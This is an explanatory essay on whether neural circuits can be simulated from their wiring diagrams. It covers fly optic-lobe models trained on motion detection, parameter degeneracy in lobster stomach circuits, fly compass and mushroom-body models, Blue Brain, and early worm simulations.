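The fly's compound eye has roughly 700 to 900 facets, each with a column of neurons behind it, and the wiring is nearly the same from column to column. Lappalainen and colleagues had only partial reconstructions of the optic lobe, so they worked out the typical wiring around one column and repeated it 721 times. Their model has 64 cell types, 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections.

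Many neurons in this part of the brain don't spike, so the model tracks each neuron's voltage $V_i$:

$$\tau_{t_i}\frac{dV_i}{dt} = -V_i + V^{\text{rest}}_{t_i} + \sum_j \alpha_{t_i t_j}\,\sigma_{t_i t_j}\,N_{ij}\,f(V_j) + e_i$$

$N_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, and $\sigma$ is their sign, $+1$ or $-1$. The function $f$ is zero until the sending neuron's voltage is positive, then rises in proportion to it. The term $e_i$ is the input from light reaching the eye, which only the photoreceptors receive. The researchers fixed the synapse counts from the connectome. They took most of the signs from data on which transmitter genes each cell type expresses, and guessed the transmitter for a minority of types.

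Training sets the other values: the time constant $\tau$, the resting voltage $V^{\text{rest}}$ and the strength per synapse $\alpha$. The subscript $t_i$ means that all neurons of a type share the same $\tau$ and $V^{\text{rest}}$. All connections from one type to another share one value of $\alpha$. Ten synapses from an Mi1 cell to a T4 cell are therefore exactly twice as strong as five, but five synapses from a different cell type could be stronger than those ten.

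One large cell needed two sets of values, so the model has 65 time constants, 65 resting voltages and 604 synapse strengths, for a total of 734 free parameters. Lappalainen and colleagues calculated how many free parameters the model would have with less information about the wiring.

| What the modeller assumes | Free parameters |
|---|---|
| Any neuron may connect to any other | 2,196,421,955 |
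| The wiring is the same in every column | 3,046,355 |
| Connections also reach no further than five columns | 384,605 |
| Only the 604 type-to-type connections in the connectome exist | 55,185 |
| Strength is also proportional to synapse count | 734 |

### Training it to see motion

Training uses 23 sequences from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film for which the true movement at every point in the image is known. The computer feeds a fragment of about 0.8 seconds to the simulated photoreceptors and lets activity spread through the network. A small separate network, the decoder, reads the activity of 34 cell types and estimates the direction and speed of movement across the image. The computer then calculates how slightly raising or lowering each parameter would change the error in this estimate, and adjusts all the parameters to reduce it. It repeats these steps about 250,000 times.

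The decoder receives only the activity at the current moment, so it can't compare one frame with the next. Any sensitivity to motion has to arise among the simulated fly neurons. The researchers used no recordings of neural activity in training, so they could test the model against published recordings.

They trained 50 models because models with the same wiring and task still made different predictions about the same cells, as Lappalainen's doctoral thesis, *From Connectome to Computation*, explains.

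None of the models is especially good at the task. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, calculated that a network which always predicts no movement would have an error of 5.77, measured as the average distance between the predicted and true movement. The better models reach about 5.3. A referee noted in the *Peer Review File*, which *Nature* published with the study, that an ordinary neural network without the fly's wiring does much better. This isn't a serious problem for Turaga and Macke, who wanted the right neurons to do the right things and didn't need an accurate motion detector.

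### Predictions against recordings

Many neurons in the optic lobe respond more strongly either when a patch brightens or when it dims. Experimenters had established this preference for 32 of the modelled cell types. The median across the 50 models was correct for all 32, and the model with the lowest task error was correct for 30.

Motion is a more demanding test. T4 and T5 are the first neurons in the fly's visual system known to respond selectively to the direction of movement. T4 detects moving bright edges and T5 detects moving dark ones, and each has four subtypes, one each for up, down, left and right. As a group, the models correctly predicted these preferences for bright and dark edges, and that the cells supplying T4 and T5 have no preference for direction. Lappalainen and colleagues compared the ten best models with 26 earlier studies and found broad agreement, including that T4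 works by combining fast excitation with delayed inhibition from a neighbouring point.

They report one clear error among the main inputs to T4 and T5. When light flashes on a single facet of the eye, the voltage of Tm4, a cell that feeds T5, falls in real flies but rises in the best-performing group of models.

Later studies of the same 50 models, which the team released as flyvis, show that the models together are much more reliable than any one of them. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, checked the preferred direction of all eight T4 and T5 subtypes in each model. Of the 400 directions, 190 were within 45 degrees of the real one, while chance would give about 100. The ten best models did somewhat better, with 51 of 80 in a similar test. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) reports that no single model has all eight subtypes right.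 In the model with the lowest error, T4d prefers dark to light. The researchers replaced T4d's parameters with those from the second-best model, a repair they could make only because physiologists had already recorded from T4d.

### What the wiring and the task each contribute

Lappalainen and colleagues then removed one kind of information at a time, training 50 new models for each case.

With the full wiring but random parameters, the models still predicted light and dark preferences accurately, but they predicted poorly which cells were selective for direction and which direction those cells preferred. The 32 correct light and dark preferences are the study's most quoted result, but they are weak evidence for task optimisation because wiring and signs are enough to produce them. They fit the view of Seung and Shiu's group at least as well. The evidence for Turaga and Macke's view comes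 from the direction-selective cells.

The models did stop predicting light and dark preferences accurately when the researchers withheld the signs and let training choose them. Shiu's feeding model similarly failed when the modellers reversed the sign of glutamate.

Withholding the synapse counts had a different effect. Models given the signs and the connections between individual neurons could still predict that T4 and T5 are selective for direction, but not which direction each subtype prefers. This makes sense because a cell's preferred direction depends on which side more of its inhibition comes from, and the synapse counts carry much of that information. When the models were given only the connections between cell types, and had to learn which individual neurons connect, their predictions were poor.

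Some distinctions between cell types mattered too. Merging the four T4 subtypes into one type, and the four T5 subtypes into another, did not make the models worse. Merging all excitatory types into one, all inhibitory types into another and the few mixed types into a third made the models as poor as those with random parameters. To use this method on another part of the brain, a modeller will need its wiring and a good catalogue of its cell types.

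These tests withheld correct information but didn't include a network with incorrect wiring. One referee asked how an artificial network with the same sparseness and general statistics would perform. Liu later scrambled the positions of the synapses within each pair of connected cell types and retrained five of the models. After 20,000 steps, the scrambled networks had a median error of 5.47, compared with 5.33 for the real wiring after the same retraining. The scrambled networks kept about two-thirds of the real network's advantage over predicting no movement.

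Even that comparison probably favours the real wiring, because retraining began from parameters already fitted to it. To measure the bias, Liu rotated the whole wiring pattern by 180 degrees. The rotated network can perform almost as well as the original, because with the same parameters it does the same calculation on a rotated image. After retraining, it still had an error of 5.60, which was worse than the scrambled wiring. The real wiring therefore doesn't seem to give much advantage at the task itself, and the stronger evidence that it matters is that models built on it predict individual neurons.

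### Equal performance, opposite tuning

In a living fly, the subtype T4c responds to bright edges moving upwards. The 50 models fell into three clusters according to how their T4c cells behaved.

| T4c response in the models | Average task error |
|---|---|
| Prefers upward movement, as in flies | 5.297 |
| Prefers downward movement | 5.316 |
| No preferred direction | 5.357 |

The gap between the correct cluster and the opposite one is 0.019, about 4% of the correct cluster's improvement over predicting no movement.

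Lappalainen and colleagues traced the difference to two inhibitory inputs, Mi4 and Mi9, which lie on opposite sides of T4c. In the correct models, Mi4 responds to light and inhibits T4c from above after a short delay. An upward-moving bright edge reaches T4c's excitatory inputs before it reaches Mi4, so T4c can respond before the inhibition arrives. A downward-moving edge reaches Mi4 first, so the delayed inhibition arrives in time to cancel much of the excitation. Mi9 responds to dark, so a bright edge doesn't trigger the same inhibition from below. In the models with the opposite tuning, Mi4 responds to dark and Mi9 responds to light. Mi9 then inhibits T4c from below, so T4c responds more strongly to downward motion.

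The task does little to rule out the reversed solution, because the decoder is trained at the same time as the rest of the model. If a model's T4c cells signal downward movement, the decoder can learn to treat their activity as downward movement.

An experimenter who measures T4c's preferred direction in a living fly can discard every model outside the correct cluster, and the remaining models will also have the correct preferences for Mi4 and Mi9. Recording Mi4 and Mi9 would likewise reveal T4c's tuning. According to Dhawan, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar reached a similar conclusion in theoretical work on such networks in general, finding that recordings from a few well-chosen neurons can often determine what the wiring alone does not.

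Lappalainen and colleagues used this approach on TmY3, a cell type that nobody had recorded from. Their models' predictions for it fell into four clusters. Only one cluster gave the correct light or dark preference for all of TmY3's known inputs, and in that cluster TmY3 detects movement from front to back or downwards. If an experiment confirms this, TmY3 will be a motion detector that works independently of T4 and T5, which physiologists missed in some 60 years of studying the fly's optic lobe.

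Low task error now looks like an unreliable way to choose between models without a recording. The researchers had suggested this method because, across the ensemble, models with lower task error had more realistic tuning, with a correlation of 0.60. *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling*, a preprint of April 2026, describes sets of models retrained under nominally identical conditions. The cluster with the lowest error did not reliably match the real fly, and small changes in performance were enough to reorder the clusters. Dhawan also found only a weak link between task error and correct preferred directions in the released models.

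### Why sparse wiring should help

Lappalainen and colleagues argued that the method worked as well as it did because neurons connect to only a small fraction of the neurons around them. With fewer connections, the modeller has fewer strengths to find, and there should be fewer ways to perform the task.

They tested this on artificial networks, where they knew the right answer. They trained networks with six hidden layers to recognise handwritten digits, removing connections until only a chosen percentage remained. Each finished network stood in for a brain. They then mapped it by recording which units were connected and whether each unit was excitatory or inhibitory, and trained a new network with the same map but without copying the connection strengths. They compared each unit's responses to 10,000 images with those of its counterpart.

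The median correlation between counterparts was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections were present, but only 0.38 when 80% were. In a second version, the map also included estimates of connection strength, each wrong by up to half, and the correlation stayed above 0.9 however dense the network was. The fly model lies between the two versions, because synapse counts give relative strengths within a pair of cell types but not absolute ones.

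A referee raised two objections to this experiment. The training in the second version penalised any departure from the estimated strengths, so the new network could be expected to end up close to the original. The low score for dense networks in the first version may be partly an artefact. A unit in a sparse network can be identified by its distinctive set of partners. In a dense network nearly every unit connects to nearly every other, so two units can exchange roles without affecting the result, and comparing a unit with its counterpart means little. The new network might use the same mechanism with the roles assigned to different units. This objection weakens the explanation for the fly results but not the results themselves, because fly neurons have distinctive partners.

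### The fly's compass

A fly keeps track of which way it is facing, even in the dark. Neurons called EPG cells form a ring, and a single bump of activity moves around it as the fly turns. Other cells push the bump left or right, and inhibitory cells keep it from spreading. Theorists call such a circuit a continuous attractor, because the bump can rest at any point on the ring. In theory, the connections have to be balanced precisely, or the bump will drift to one of a few positions or die out.

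That makes the compass a hard test for any method that starts from real wiring, which is irregular. In *From Synapses to Dynamics*, Duan, Dong and Fiete (2025) fitted the unknown parameters of the fly's head-direction circuit by cell type, using training objectives that needed no labelled examples. The resulting network held a heading and updated it correctly over a range of turning speeds, even though the wiring is noticeably different from a perfect ring.

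Liu's results suggest that the wiring accounts for much of the network's ability to hold a bump of activity. Liu tried 400 combinations of six shared parameters without training the network. Networks with the real wiring held a bump in 42% of the combinations, and randomly rewired networks held one in none.

Two 2026 results make it harder to believe that training finds the fly's own parameter values. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, trained networks on compass wiring from four flies. The successful networks held a heading to within 0.3 to 1.6 degrees, but strengthening or weakening every connection by just 1% increased the error to between 10 and 28 degrees. A living fly's synapses can hardly be that exact, and imaging shows that its compass drifts gradually in darkness. The trained networks were therefore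 more accurate than the fly's compass but much more sensitive to small changes in connection strength.

Yad and Nabila then moved the trained parameters from one fly's wiring to another's, matching the neurons one to one. The median error was between 82 and 92 degrees, when guessing would give 90. Refitting about 30 values, one for each cell type, restored performance in only some of the networks. Parameters fitted to one map also failed on another map of the same fly made with different synapse-detection software, so training had partly fitted them to quirks of the reconstruction. Adding noise during training made the networks less fragile but also less accurate, and most still transferred badly.

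The other result comes from Liu's model of the mushroom body, the brain region where flies learn which smells go with reward or punishment. A smell activates a small fraction of the region's neurons, called Kenyon cells, which come in three main classes. The model learned best when few of the active cells belonged to the α′β′ class, so someone who tuned it until it learned would choose a low α′β′ share, usually below about 18%. Imaging of living flies implies a share of about 44%. When Liu set the share near that value, the model with the real wiring learned in only 1 of 120 combinations of the other parameters.

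Real flies learn well, so either the model must be missing something or the imaging doesn't apply to this kind of learning. Tuning would have hidden the problem by choosing a false value to make up for it. Any task-optimised model carries this risk, because training will adjust whatever parameters it can to compensate for mechanisms the modeller left out. For example, the flyvis models leave out electrical synapses and neuromodulation, and their fitted time constants and strengths may partly compensate for their absence.

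### Does choosing the task import the understanding?

Task optimisation requires someone to decide what the circuit does before training begins. In the first version of their abstract, Lappalainen and colleagues wrote that connectivity measurements alone could predict the neural activity underlying neural computation. A referee objected that this was incorrect because the models also used knowledge of the task, and the researchers needed known tuning to choose between clusters. In the published version they wrote of predicting the activity that underlies "a specified neural computation", and they told the referees they had never meant to suggest that recordings were unnecessary.

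The choice of task does depend on some understanding of the fly, though less than the objection might suggest. According to Machine Learning for Science (2024), the website of Macke's group, the researchers chose motion detection because it matters for a fly's survival. Someone could make that choice by watching flies, without studying their brains. The task doesn't specify which of the 64 cell types should detect motion, which should respond more to light than to dark, or where the delayed inhibition should come from. Most of those details came from the models, and the recordings matched many of them.

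The researchers also corrected some of the anatomy by hand. The automatic reconstruction had missed part of an asymmetry in the connections from Tm9 cells to T5, so they substituted the pattern reported in an earlier study, according to the supplement to *Connectome-constrained networks*. Direction selectivity depends on this kind of asymmetry. The correction doesn't make the test circular, because it came from published anatomy and not from recordings, but people who knew less about T5 might not have noticed the gap.

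It is harder to know whether the task is the right one, because good performance doesn't show that. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) describes a network with the wiring of a fly's whole brain that learned to add numbers such as 38 and 45. It had a trainable value for every connection, which gave it far more freedom than 734 shared parameters allow, but no one would conclude from this that the fly's brain is for arithmetic. A referee of the flyvis study asked what would happen if the network were trained on another of the optic lobe's jobs, such as detecting colour or shape. Lappalainen and colleagues acknowledge in the published paper that motion detection is only one of the computations the visual system performs.

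Some researchers have tried to avoid naming a task. In *Connectome Constrained Unsupervised Learning Reveals Emergent Visual*, Toyoda (2025) trained a network with optic-lobe wiring as an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then reconstructs it. This requires much less knowledge of the circuit, but it still assumes that the circuit's purpose is to preserve information, and a real visual system discards a great deal. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory fitted a model to behaviour instead. His group silenced chosen neurons in courting male flies, recorded how the courtship changed, and trained the model to reproduce those changes. He told The Transmitter that the more faithful a model is to the connectome, the harder it is to train to match behaviour or recordings.

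The most important limit for anyone hoping to copy a brain without understanding it is that training on a task constrains only what the task uses. Dhawan tested this with an optical illusion. Flies turn when they see a stationary pattern of repeated light-to-dark gradients, as if it were moving, and the effect largely disappears when experimenters silence two cell types, T4 and T5, which the flyvis models also contain. Dhawan predicted in advance that at least 35 of the 50 models would show the illusion, and that it would reverse when the gradients did. Only three models responded correctly to each version of the pattern, and none to both. Training the models to estimate real movement accurately did not reward them for reproducing the fly's error, and may even have removed it.

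Turaga and Macke's group would like to extend the method to a whole fly. In their reply to the referees, they estimated that such a model would have about 38,835 free parameters, against roughly 17 billion for a network of the same size with unknown wiring. Constraining all of those parameters would require a broad set of tasks, and nobody has a complete list of what a fly's brain does. Turaga's group has already trained an artificial network to make a simulated fly body walk and fly, and the connectome could in principle replace that network. Training it to walk and fly might then fix many of the parameters in the circuits that control movement, but it would reveal much less about the circuits for courtship or memory, which can stay idle while the simulated fly walks.

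## The view that wiring leaves behaviour open

The 50 models of the fly's visual system shared the same wiring and scored almost equally on the task, but their T4c cells differed in whether they responded most to upward motion. Eve Marder of Brandeis University has seen comparable results for decades in a much smaller system, the cluster of neurons that controls the stomach of a crab or lobster. The Transmitter credits her and Cori Bargmann, who studies the worm, with setting out some of the early doubts about connectomics in a 2013 commentary. They asked what a modeller would need to know besides the connections.

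Marder and Bargmann expected wiring maps to be useful. But biologists had worked out the wiring of two small systems, the worm's from microscope images and the crab stomach's mostly from electrode recordings, and in neither case could anyone work out the circuit's activity from the diagram. One reason is that two neurons are often linked by several routes, some chemical and some electrical, which may have opposite effects. Neuromodulators strengthen some routes and silence others. Neurons also differ in their ion channels, so the same input can make one neuron fire steadily and another in bursts. On this view, a wiring diagram describes a set of possible circuits, and the animal's chemical state determines which is operating.

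The view makes two claims. The first is that one wiring diagram can produce many behaviours. If so, Seung cannot work out the behaviour from the diagram alone. The second is that many sets of parameters can produce the same behaviour, which biologists call degeneracy. If so, Turaga and Macke cannot be sure that training a model until it behaves correctly will recover the real parameters.

### Two neurons with fixed wiring

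Both claims hold even for a circuit of two neurons that inhibit each other. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be their activities, $I$ the input each receives from outside, $w$ the strength of the inhibition, and $g$ the gain, meaning how strongly a neuron responds to its total input:

$$\tau\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -x_1 + g(I - w x_2), \qquad \tau\frac{dx_2}{dt} = -x_2 + g(I - w x_1)$$

Activity cannot fall below zero. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives a rule for the difference between the neurons, $D = x_1 - x_2$:

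$$\tau\frac{dD}{dt} = (gw - 1)\,D$$

Suppose the wiring is fixed at $w = 2$, the outside input is $I = 1$, and one neuron starts ahead by 0.01. At a gain of 0.4, $gw - 1$ is $-0.2$, so the difference shrinks and both neurons settle at an activity of about 0.22. At a gain of 0.6, $gw - 1$ is $+0.2$, so the difference grows. After about 20 time constants, or 0.4 seconds if $\tau$ is 20 ms, the weaker neuron falls silent, and the other settles at 0.6. The circuit therefore evens out its inputs at the lower gain but chooses between them at the higher one. A connectome would show the same two neurons and the same synapses in both cases, because it doesn't record gain.

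The second claim follows from the same equations. Only the products $gw$ and $gI$ affect the activity, so a circuit with twice the weight, twice the outside input and half the gain behaves identically at every moment. But these products would no longer match if a neuromodulator lowered the gain of every neuron in both circuits by 0.08.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, $w$ | 2 | 4 |
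| Outside input, $I$ | 1 | 2 |
| Gain, $g$ | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| $gw$ before the neuromodulator | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Behaviour before | one neuron wins | one neuron wins |
| $gw$ after the neuromodulator | 1.04 | 0.88 |
| Behaviour after | one neuron wins | both settle at the same level |

If A were the animal and B the copy, the copy would pass every test run without the neuromodulator and fail when the neuromodulator was present. In this example, comparing the wiring would reveal the error, because B's weight is wrong. In a real connectome, though, the synapse count is only a proxy for the weight, and a modeller who has chosen the wrong strength per synapse can offset that error with the wrong gain.

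Marder's laboratory built a living version of the two-neuron circuit. The researchers took two neurons that don't normally connect from a crustacean's stomach ganglion and joined them through a computer, which measured each neuron's voltage and injected the current that an inhibitory synapse would have produced. The neurons took turns firing. The length of the cycle changed greatly when the researchers changed the strength of the artificial synapses, and also when they changed a single ion current without changing the synapses.

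### Twenty million lobster circuits

A lobster's stomach ganglion has about 30 neurons, and some of them produce the pyloric rhythm, a repeating sequence of three bursts that moves part of the stomach. Pacemaker neurons fire first and inhibit two kinds of follower neuron, called LP and PY. When the inhibition ends, the followers rebound and fire, LP before PY, and then the pacemakers fire again. Each cycle takes about a second and a half.

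Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely a lobster has to set its synapses and neurons to produce this rhythm. They reduced the circuit to three model neurons, one for the pacemakers, one for LP and one for all the PY cells, joined by seven inhibitory synapses. They chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, each with a different mixture of ion channels. Four of the synapses could take any of five strengths, from zero to 100 nanosiemens, enough to dominate the receiving cell. The other three, onto PY, could take any of six. They then simulated every combination, $5^6 \times 6^4$, or 20,250,000 circuits, which took several months on a cluster of computers.

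About 4 million of these circuits, or 20%, fired their bursts in the right order. For a stricter test, Prinz and colleagues recorded the rhythm in 99 lobsters and measured 15 of its features, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. A circuit passed only if all 15 features fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' averages, and 452,516 did.

The successful circuits had little in common. All 150 combinations of model neurons appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to 100 nanosiemens. The seventh, from LP to PY, was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the successful circuits. That synapse is also weak in real lobsters, which is some evidence that the limit seen in the simulation reflects a real constraint.

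Prinz and colleagues also used a stricter test, because the 15 ranges came from 99 different animals and might have been too loose. They picked three successful circuits, one fast, one medium and one slow, and looked for others that matched each of them to within 10% on every feature. They found 534, 633 and 207 matches, respectively. Within these groups, most synapses still covered the whole range of strengths.

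They also found the opposite case, in which circuits with identical synapses behaved differently. One set of synaptic strengths produced a normal rhythm with one choice of neurons, but irregular bursts, bursts in the wrong order, or no rhythm with other choices.

The choice of parameters still matters, since 97.8% of the combinations failed. Whether a combination works depends on how its values fit together, because a strong synapse in one place can make up for a weak one elsewhere or for a less excitable neuron. The common practice of filling in a model with average values from the literature can therefore fail, because the average of several working combinations may not work, even if each animal's own combination does.

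A later study in the same line of work, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic*, updates the 2004 model and varies the properties of 100 circuits that have different parameters but similar rhythms. The rhythms survived changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons' own ion channels. If that is true more widely, errors in the properties that connectomes leave out do more damage than errors in the properties they record.

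A simulation can show that many circuits would work, but not that lobsters use them. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models could settle how tightly real animals control their parameters. Evolution and development might keep every lobster in one small region of the space that Prinz and colleagues searched. Recordings from the same identifiable neuron in different animals provide some direct evidence against this, showing severalfold differences in the density of particular ion channels. These differences are smaller than those in the simulation, where synapses varied from absent to overwhelming, but far too large for a modeller to ignore.

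### One circuit, several rhythms

Degeneracy matters more to someone copying an animal when the copied circuit has to do several things, as the stomach circuit does. Besides the pyloric rhythm, the ganglion produces a slower one that moves the animal's internal teeth and starts and stops with signals from elsewhere in the nervous system. The neurons that produce the two rhythms are heavily interconnected, and some switch between rhythms, although textbooks assign each neuron to just one.

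Neuromodulators control much of this, and they can alter every neuron and synapse in the ganglion. Depending on which are present, a synapse visible to an anatomist may have no effect, and a steadily firing neuron may start to burst. The whole circuit can speed up, slow down, change the order of its bursts or stop. The wiring stays the same throughout, and most of these changes take seconds or minutes, too fast for the animal to have grown new connections.

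The vertebrate retina, like the circuits that control crustacean stomachs, can work in different ways with the same wiring. Around dawn, certain retinal cells release dopamine, which closes electrical synapses on the pathway from the rods, the receptors for dim light. This suits the retina to daylight, giving it finer resolution but less sensitivity.

Prinz and colleagues saw that neuromodulators might reduce degeneracy as well as add to the difficulty. A lobster's circuit has to work under many chemical conditions, so perhaps only a few of their 452,516 circuits would work in all of them. Modellers later tested this by simulating dopamine and a drug that blocks a potassium channel. Some circuits failed, but those that responded correctly still differed widely in their synapses and neurons.

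*Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (Fyon, Franci and colleagues, 2026) combines degeneracy and neuromodulation in one model. The researchers simulated a small network that drives four legs, with one set of neurons for galloping and another for trotting, using a neuron model based on the crustacean stomach. They switched gaits by changing the neurons' ion channels while keeping the connections fixed, whereas most engineers change the connections. The neurons for the chosen gait then fired in bursts and set the pattern of leg movement, while the others fired steadily.

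The model switched from gallop to trot in 200 versions of the network, whose ion-channel densities varied up to fivefold. The switch needed a controller that tracked each neuron's state and adjusted its channels until the neuron reached a target. A fixed dose of neuromodulator would not have been reliable, because neurons that behave alike can respond very differently to the same change, as circuits A and B did above. A copied brain with the right behaviour but the wrong parameters would face this problem whenever its chemistry changed, since a dose copied from the animal might not have the same effect.

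The wiring still limited this model's behaviour. When Fyon and colleagues replaced each gait's pair of mutually inhibiting control neurons with a single neuron, the model produced no stable gait.

### How far a few recordings go

If wiring leaves the dynamics open, the natural remedy is to record from the living brain. Recording from every neuron would defeat much of the purpose of the map, so it matters how many are enough. *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) studies this with pairs of artificial networks. The teacher network represents the brain, and the student network gets the teacher's complete wiring but not its gains or the other properties of its neurons. The researchers adjust the student's missing values until it matches recordings from some of the teacher's neurons, then check whether it also predicts the activity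 of the rest.

Without recordings, the student's wiring is compatible with many patterns of activity, so the student can diverge from the teacher even though every connection is correct. This happens in the two-neuron circuit whenever the teacher's gain is above 0.5 and the student's is below it. With recordings from a small number of neurons, the student predicted the activity of the unrecorded ones well above chance. When Beiran and Litwin-Kumar withheld the wiring, the same procedure failed. They got these results in several kinds of network, including two built from fly connectomes, which model the circuits that move a larva's muscles and the adult's compass.

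The number of neurons needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity (the number of independent patterns needed to describe what all the neurons are doing), not on the size of the network. In the fly's compass, for example, you can infer roughly what every cell is doing from the position of one bump of activity on a ring, so recording a few well-chosen cells is very informative. Researchers can also use the theory to choose which neurons to record first.

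This is the most encouraging result for copying a brain from its wiring and a modest amount of physiology, and it comes from people who accept that the wiring alone is not enough. But it makes the generous assumption that the teacher and the student follow the same equations, so the right answer is always among those the student can reach. A fly model lacks some of the fly's mechanisms, so fitting it to recordings could produce false values, as tuning did in Liu's model of the mushroom body.

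Low dimensionality also depends on what the animal is doing. The number of neurons that must be recorded presumably grows with the range of behaviour the copy has to reproduce, though it may not grow with the size of the brain.

### Blue Brain and the case for more detail

Another possible answer to Marder and Bargmann is to add the missing biology to the model. The Blue Brain Project, which Henry Markram founded in Lausanne in 2005, was the largest attempt at this. In 2015 his team published a reconstruction of about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses, representing less than a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex. The model neurons had realistic branches and many kinds of ion channel. Blue Brain tested biological detail more than measured wiring, because the team had no connectome for this tissue. It placed the synapses by rule, where the branches of neighbouring neurons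 came close enough to touch.

A reviewer of *The digital sphinx*, a 2026 study that joins a worm's wiring to a simulated fly's body, cites "the failed Blue Brain mega-project" and Marder's work as a warning against assuming that more detail will bring deeper insight or a working simulation. The reviewer adds that it is generally unclear which biological quantities to measure and how finely to measure them.

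Markram's team answered this kind of criticism by presenting the reconstruction as a first draft, to be improved as data came in. They also reported that it reproduced a range of laboratory findings without anyone tuning its parameters to fit them. This is some evidence in the model's favour, because a model with so many parameters could easily have produced nothing like cortical activity. But a small piece of cortex has no behaviour of its own, so the project never tested whether detail is enough to reproduce behaviour. The simulated tissue could also switch sharply between synchronised and unsynchronised firing, depending on conditions such as the level of calcium around the cells, so even a detailed model has to be given the right chemical state.

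A simpler model of the monkey brain shows how sensitive activity can be to small changes in input. In *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome*, Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017) simulated all the vision-related areas of the macaque's cortex with leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, combining the available data on how the areas and layers connect. In most areas, the excitatory neurons of the two deepest layers were almost silent, unlike those of a real monkey. The obvious correction was to increase these neurons' outside input slightly, but the researchers calculated that an increase of less than 0.8% was enough to tip the network into a state in which neurons fired at unrealistically high rates.

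Schuecker and colleagues solved this by requiring that every layer be active and that activity not grow out of control, then calculating which connections would have to change to meet both requirements. The changes were small and within the uncertainty of the anatomical data. The method works, but it reverses the original plan by using knowledge of the brain's activity to correct the wiring.

Added detail does seem to help when it is tested against the right experiment. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* (Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues) compares standard artificial networks with networks that have some biological constraints. The constrained networks better predicted the effects of disturbing neurons with light. Predicting a disturbance is a better test of a copy than matching normal activity, since it can distinguish models that otherwise behave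 alike.

*Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (March 2026) proposes estimating the missing parameters from the tissue itself. The proposed program would learn from paired data to translate the fine molecular structure of neurons into simulation parameters, giving a range of probable values for each parameter instead of a single guess. This is a sensible response to degeneracy, provided the ranges preserve how the parameters vary together. If the program estimated each one separately, a modeller could draw plausible values for every neuron and still build one of the 97.8% of circuits that don't work.

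### Are fly circuits easier?

Defenders of connectome simulation can answer that the lobster's circuit is close to a worst case. The three-neuron model has five of the six possible one-way links between different neurons, so almost any change can be offset elsewhere. The fly's wiring is far sparser, so it should allow far fewer alternative solutions, as Lappalainen and colleagues found with artificial networks.

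This reply has some force, but a brain that is sparsely wired overall can still contain densely wired small circuits. The three neurons that Pugliese and colleagues identified for walking have four of their six possible links, nearly as many as the lobster model. They kept their rhythm when given random parameter values, but those values came from a much narrower range than Prinz and colleagues searched. The two results are compatible, and neither shows how much real fly neurons vary.

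Liu examined the question more directly in models of the fly's mushroom body and compass, using eight claims that the real wiring outperforms some altered version. For each unmeasured property of the neurons, Liu asked whether knowing its value to within a fifth of its plausible range could reverse the verdict. In 50 of 52 cases it could not. Both exceptions involved the share of α′β′ cells among the active Kenyon cells, and the mushroom-body model had also failed when this share was set to the value implied by imaging. Claims that a circuit's wiring matters are therefore often safer than the lobster work might suggest.

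Wiring can affect behaviour without determining it. Liu's compass model did far better with the real wiring than with random wiring, but it still failed in more than half of the parameter combinations. The result depended mainly on the balance between excitation and inhibition. The excitatory and inhibitory gains had much more effect in combination than separately, so measuring only one would not have been enough to predict the result.

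The compass and the two-neuron circuit are both loops, in which neurons affect their own later activity. In a loop, a small error in gain can feed back on itself and change the kind of behaviour that results. In a simple chain from sense organ to muscle, the same error mostly makes the response stronger or weaker, unless it pushes some neuron across its threshold. This may be why Shiu's model of feeding tolerated sizeable changes in synaptic strength. The model's successes are good evidence about short reflexes but a poor guide to circuits that hold a memory, choose between actions or keep a rhythm going.

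Stereotyped wiring helps in a more practical way, because biologists can record a cell type once and use the result in many models. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory suggests that they may not need to record very many. But neurons with the same wiring can differ in their other properties, as they do in the lobster.

Marder doesn't object to the fly simulations as a start. She told The Transmitter that researchers would probably learn a lot once they added electrical synapses, because a map of chemical synapses alone misses many parallel pathways. The worm's map already includes electrical synapses, so by this reasoning the worm should have been the easiest animal to copy.

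## What the worm's wiring diagram has and has not explained

Forty years after White and colleagues published the worm's wiring diagram, no simulation reproduces more than a small part of the animal's behaviour, mostly crawling. The real worm, with its 302 neurons, "feeds, mates, flees and makes complex decisions" (*Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, The Transmitter, 2026). It also learns, and some of its memories last a day.

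In his debate with Movshon, Seung blamed the lack of progress on the difficulty of recording from the worm's neurons. That explanation is weaker now that biologists can record from nearly every neuron in a worm's head while stimulating them one at a time, and so can compare the neurons' activity with predictions based on the wiring.

### Crawling simulations and a wheeled robot

In Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*, a researcher who works on the problem describes more than 25 years of disappointing attempts to simulate the worm's brain. A team at Hiroshima University got further than most in 2004, with a simulated worm that responded to a virtual poke on the head but did little else. The team had a map of the neurons but didn't know their electrical properties, so it used machine learning to find values that produced the right response.

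OpenWorm, an open-source collaboration launched in 2011, set out to simulate the whole worm, starting from its individual cells. In *OpenWorm*, Sarma, Lee and colleagues (2018) describe the two main parts of the project's software. One simulates the neurons and muscles, with connections taken from the connectome. The other simulates the body as a large number of particles that obey the physics of soft tissue and fluid. When a simulated muscle cell becomes active, it contracts and bends the body.

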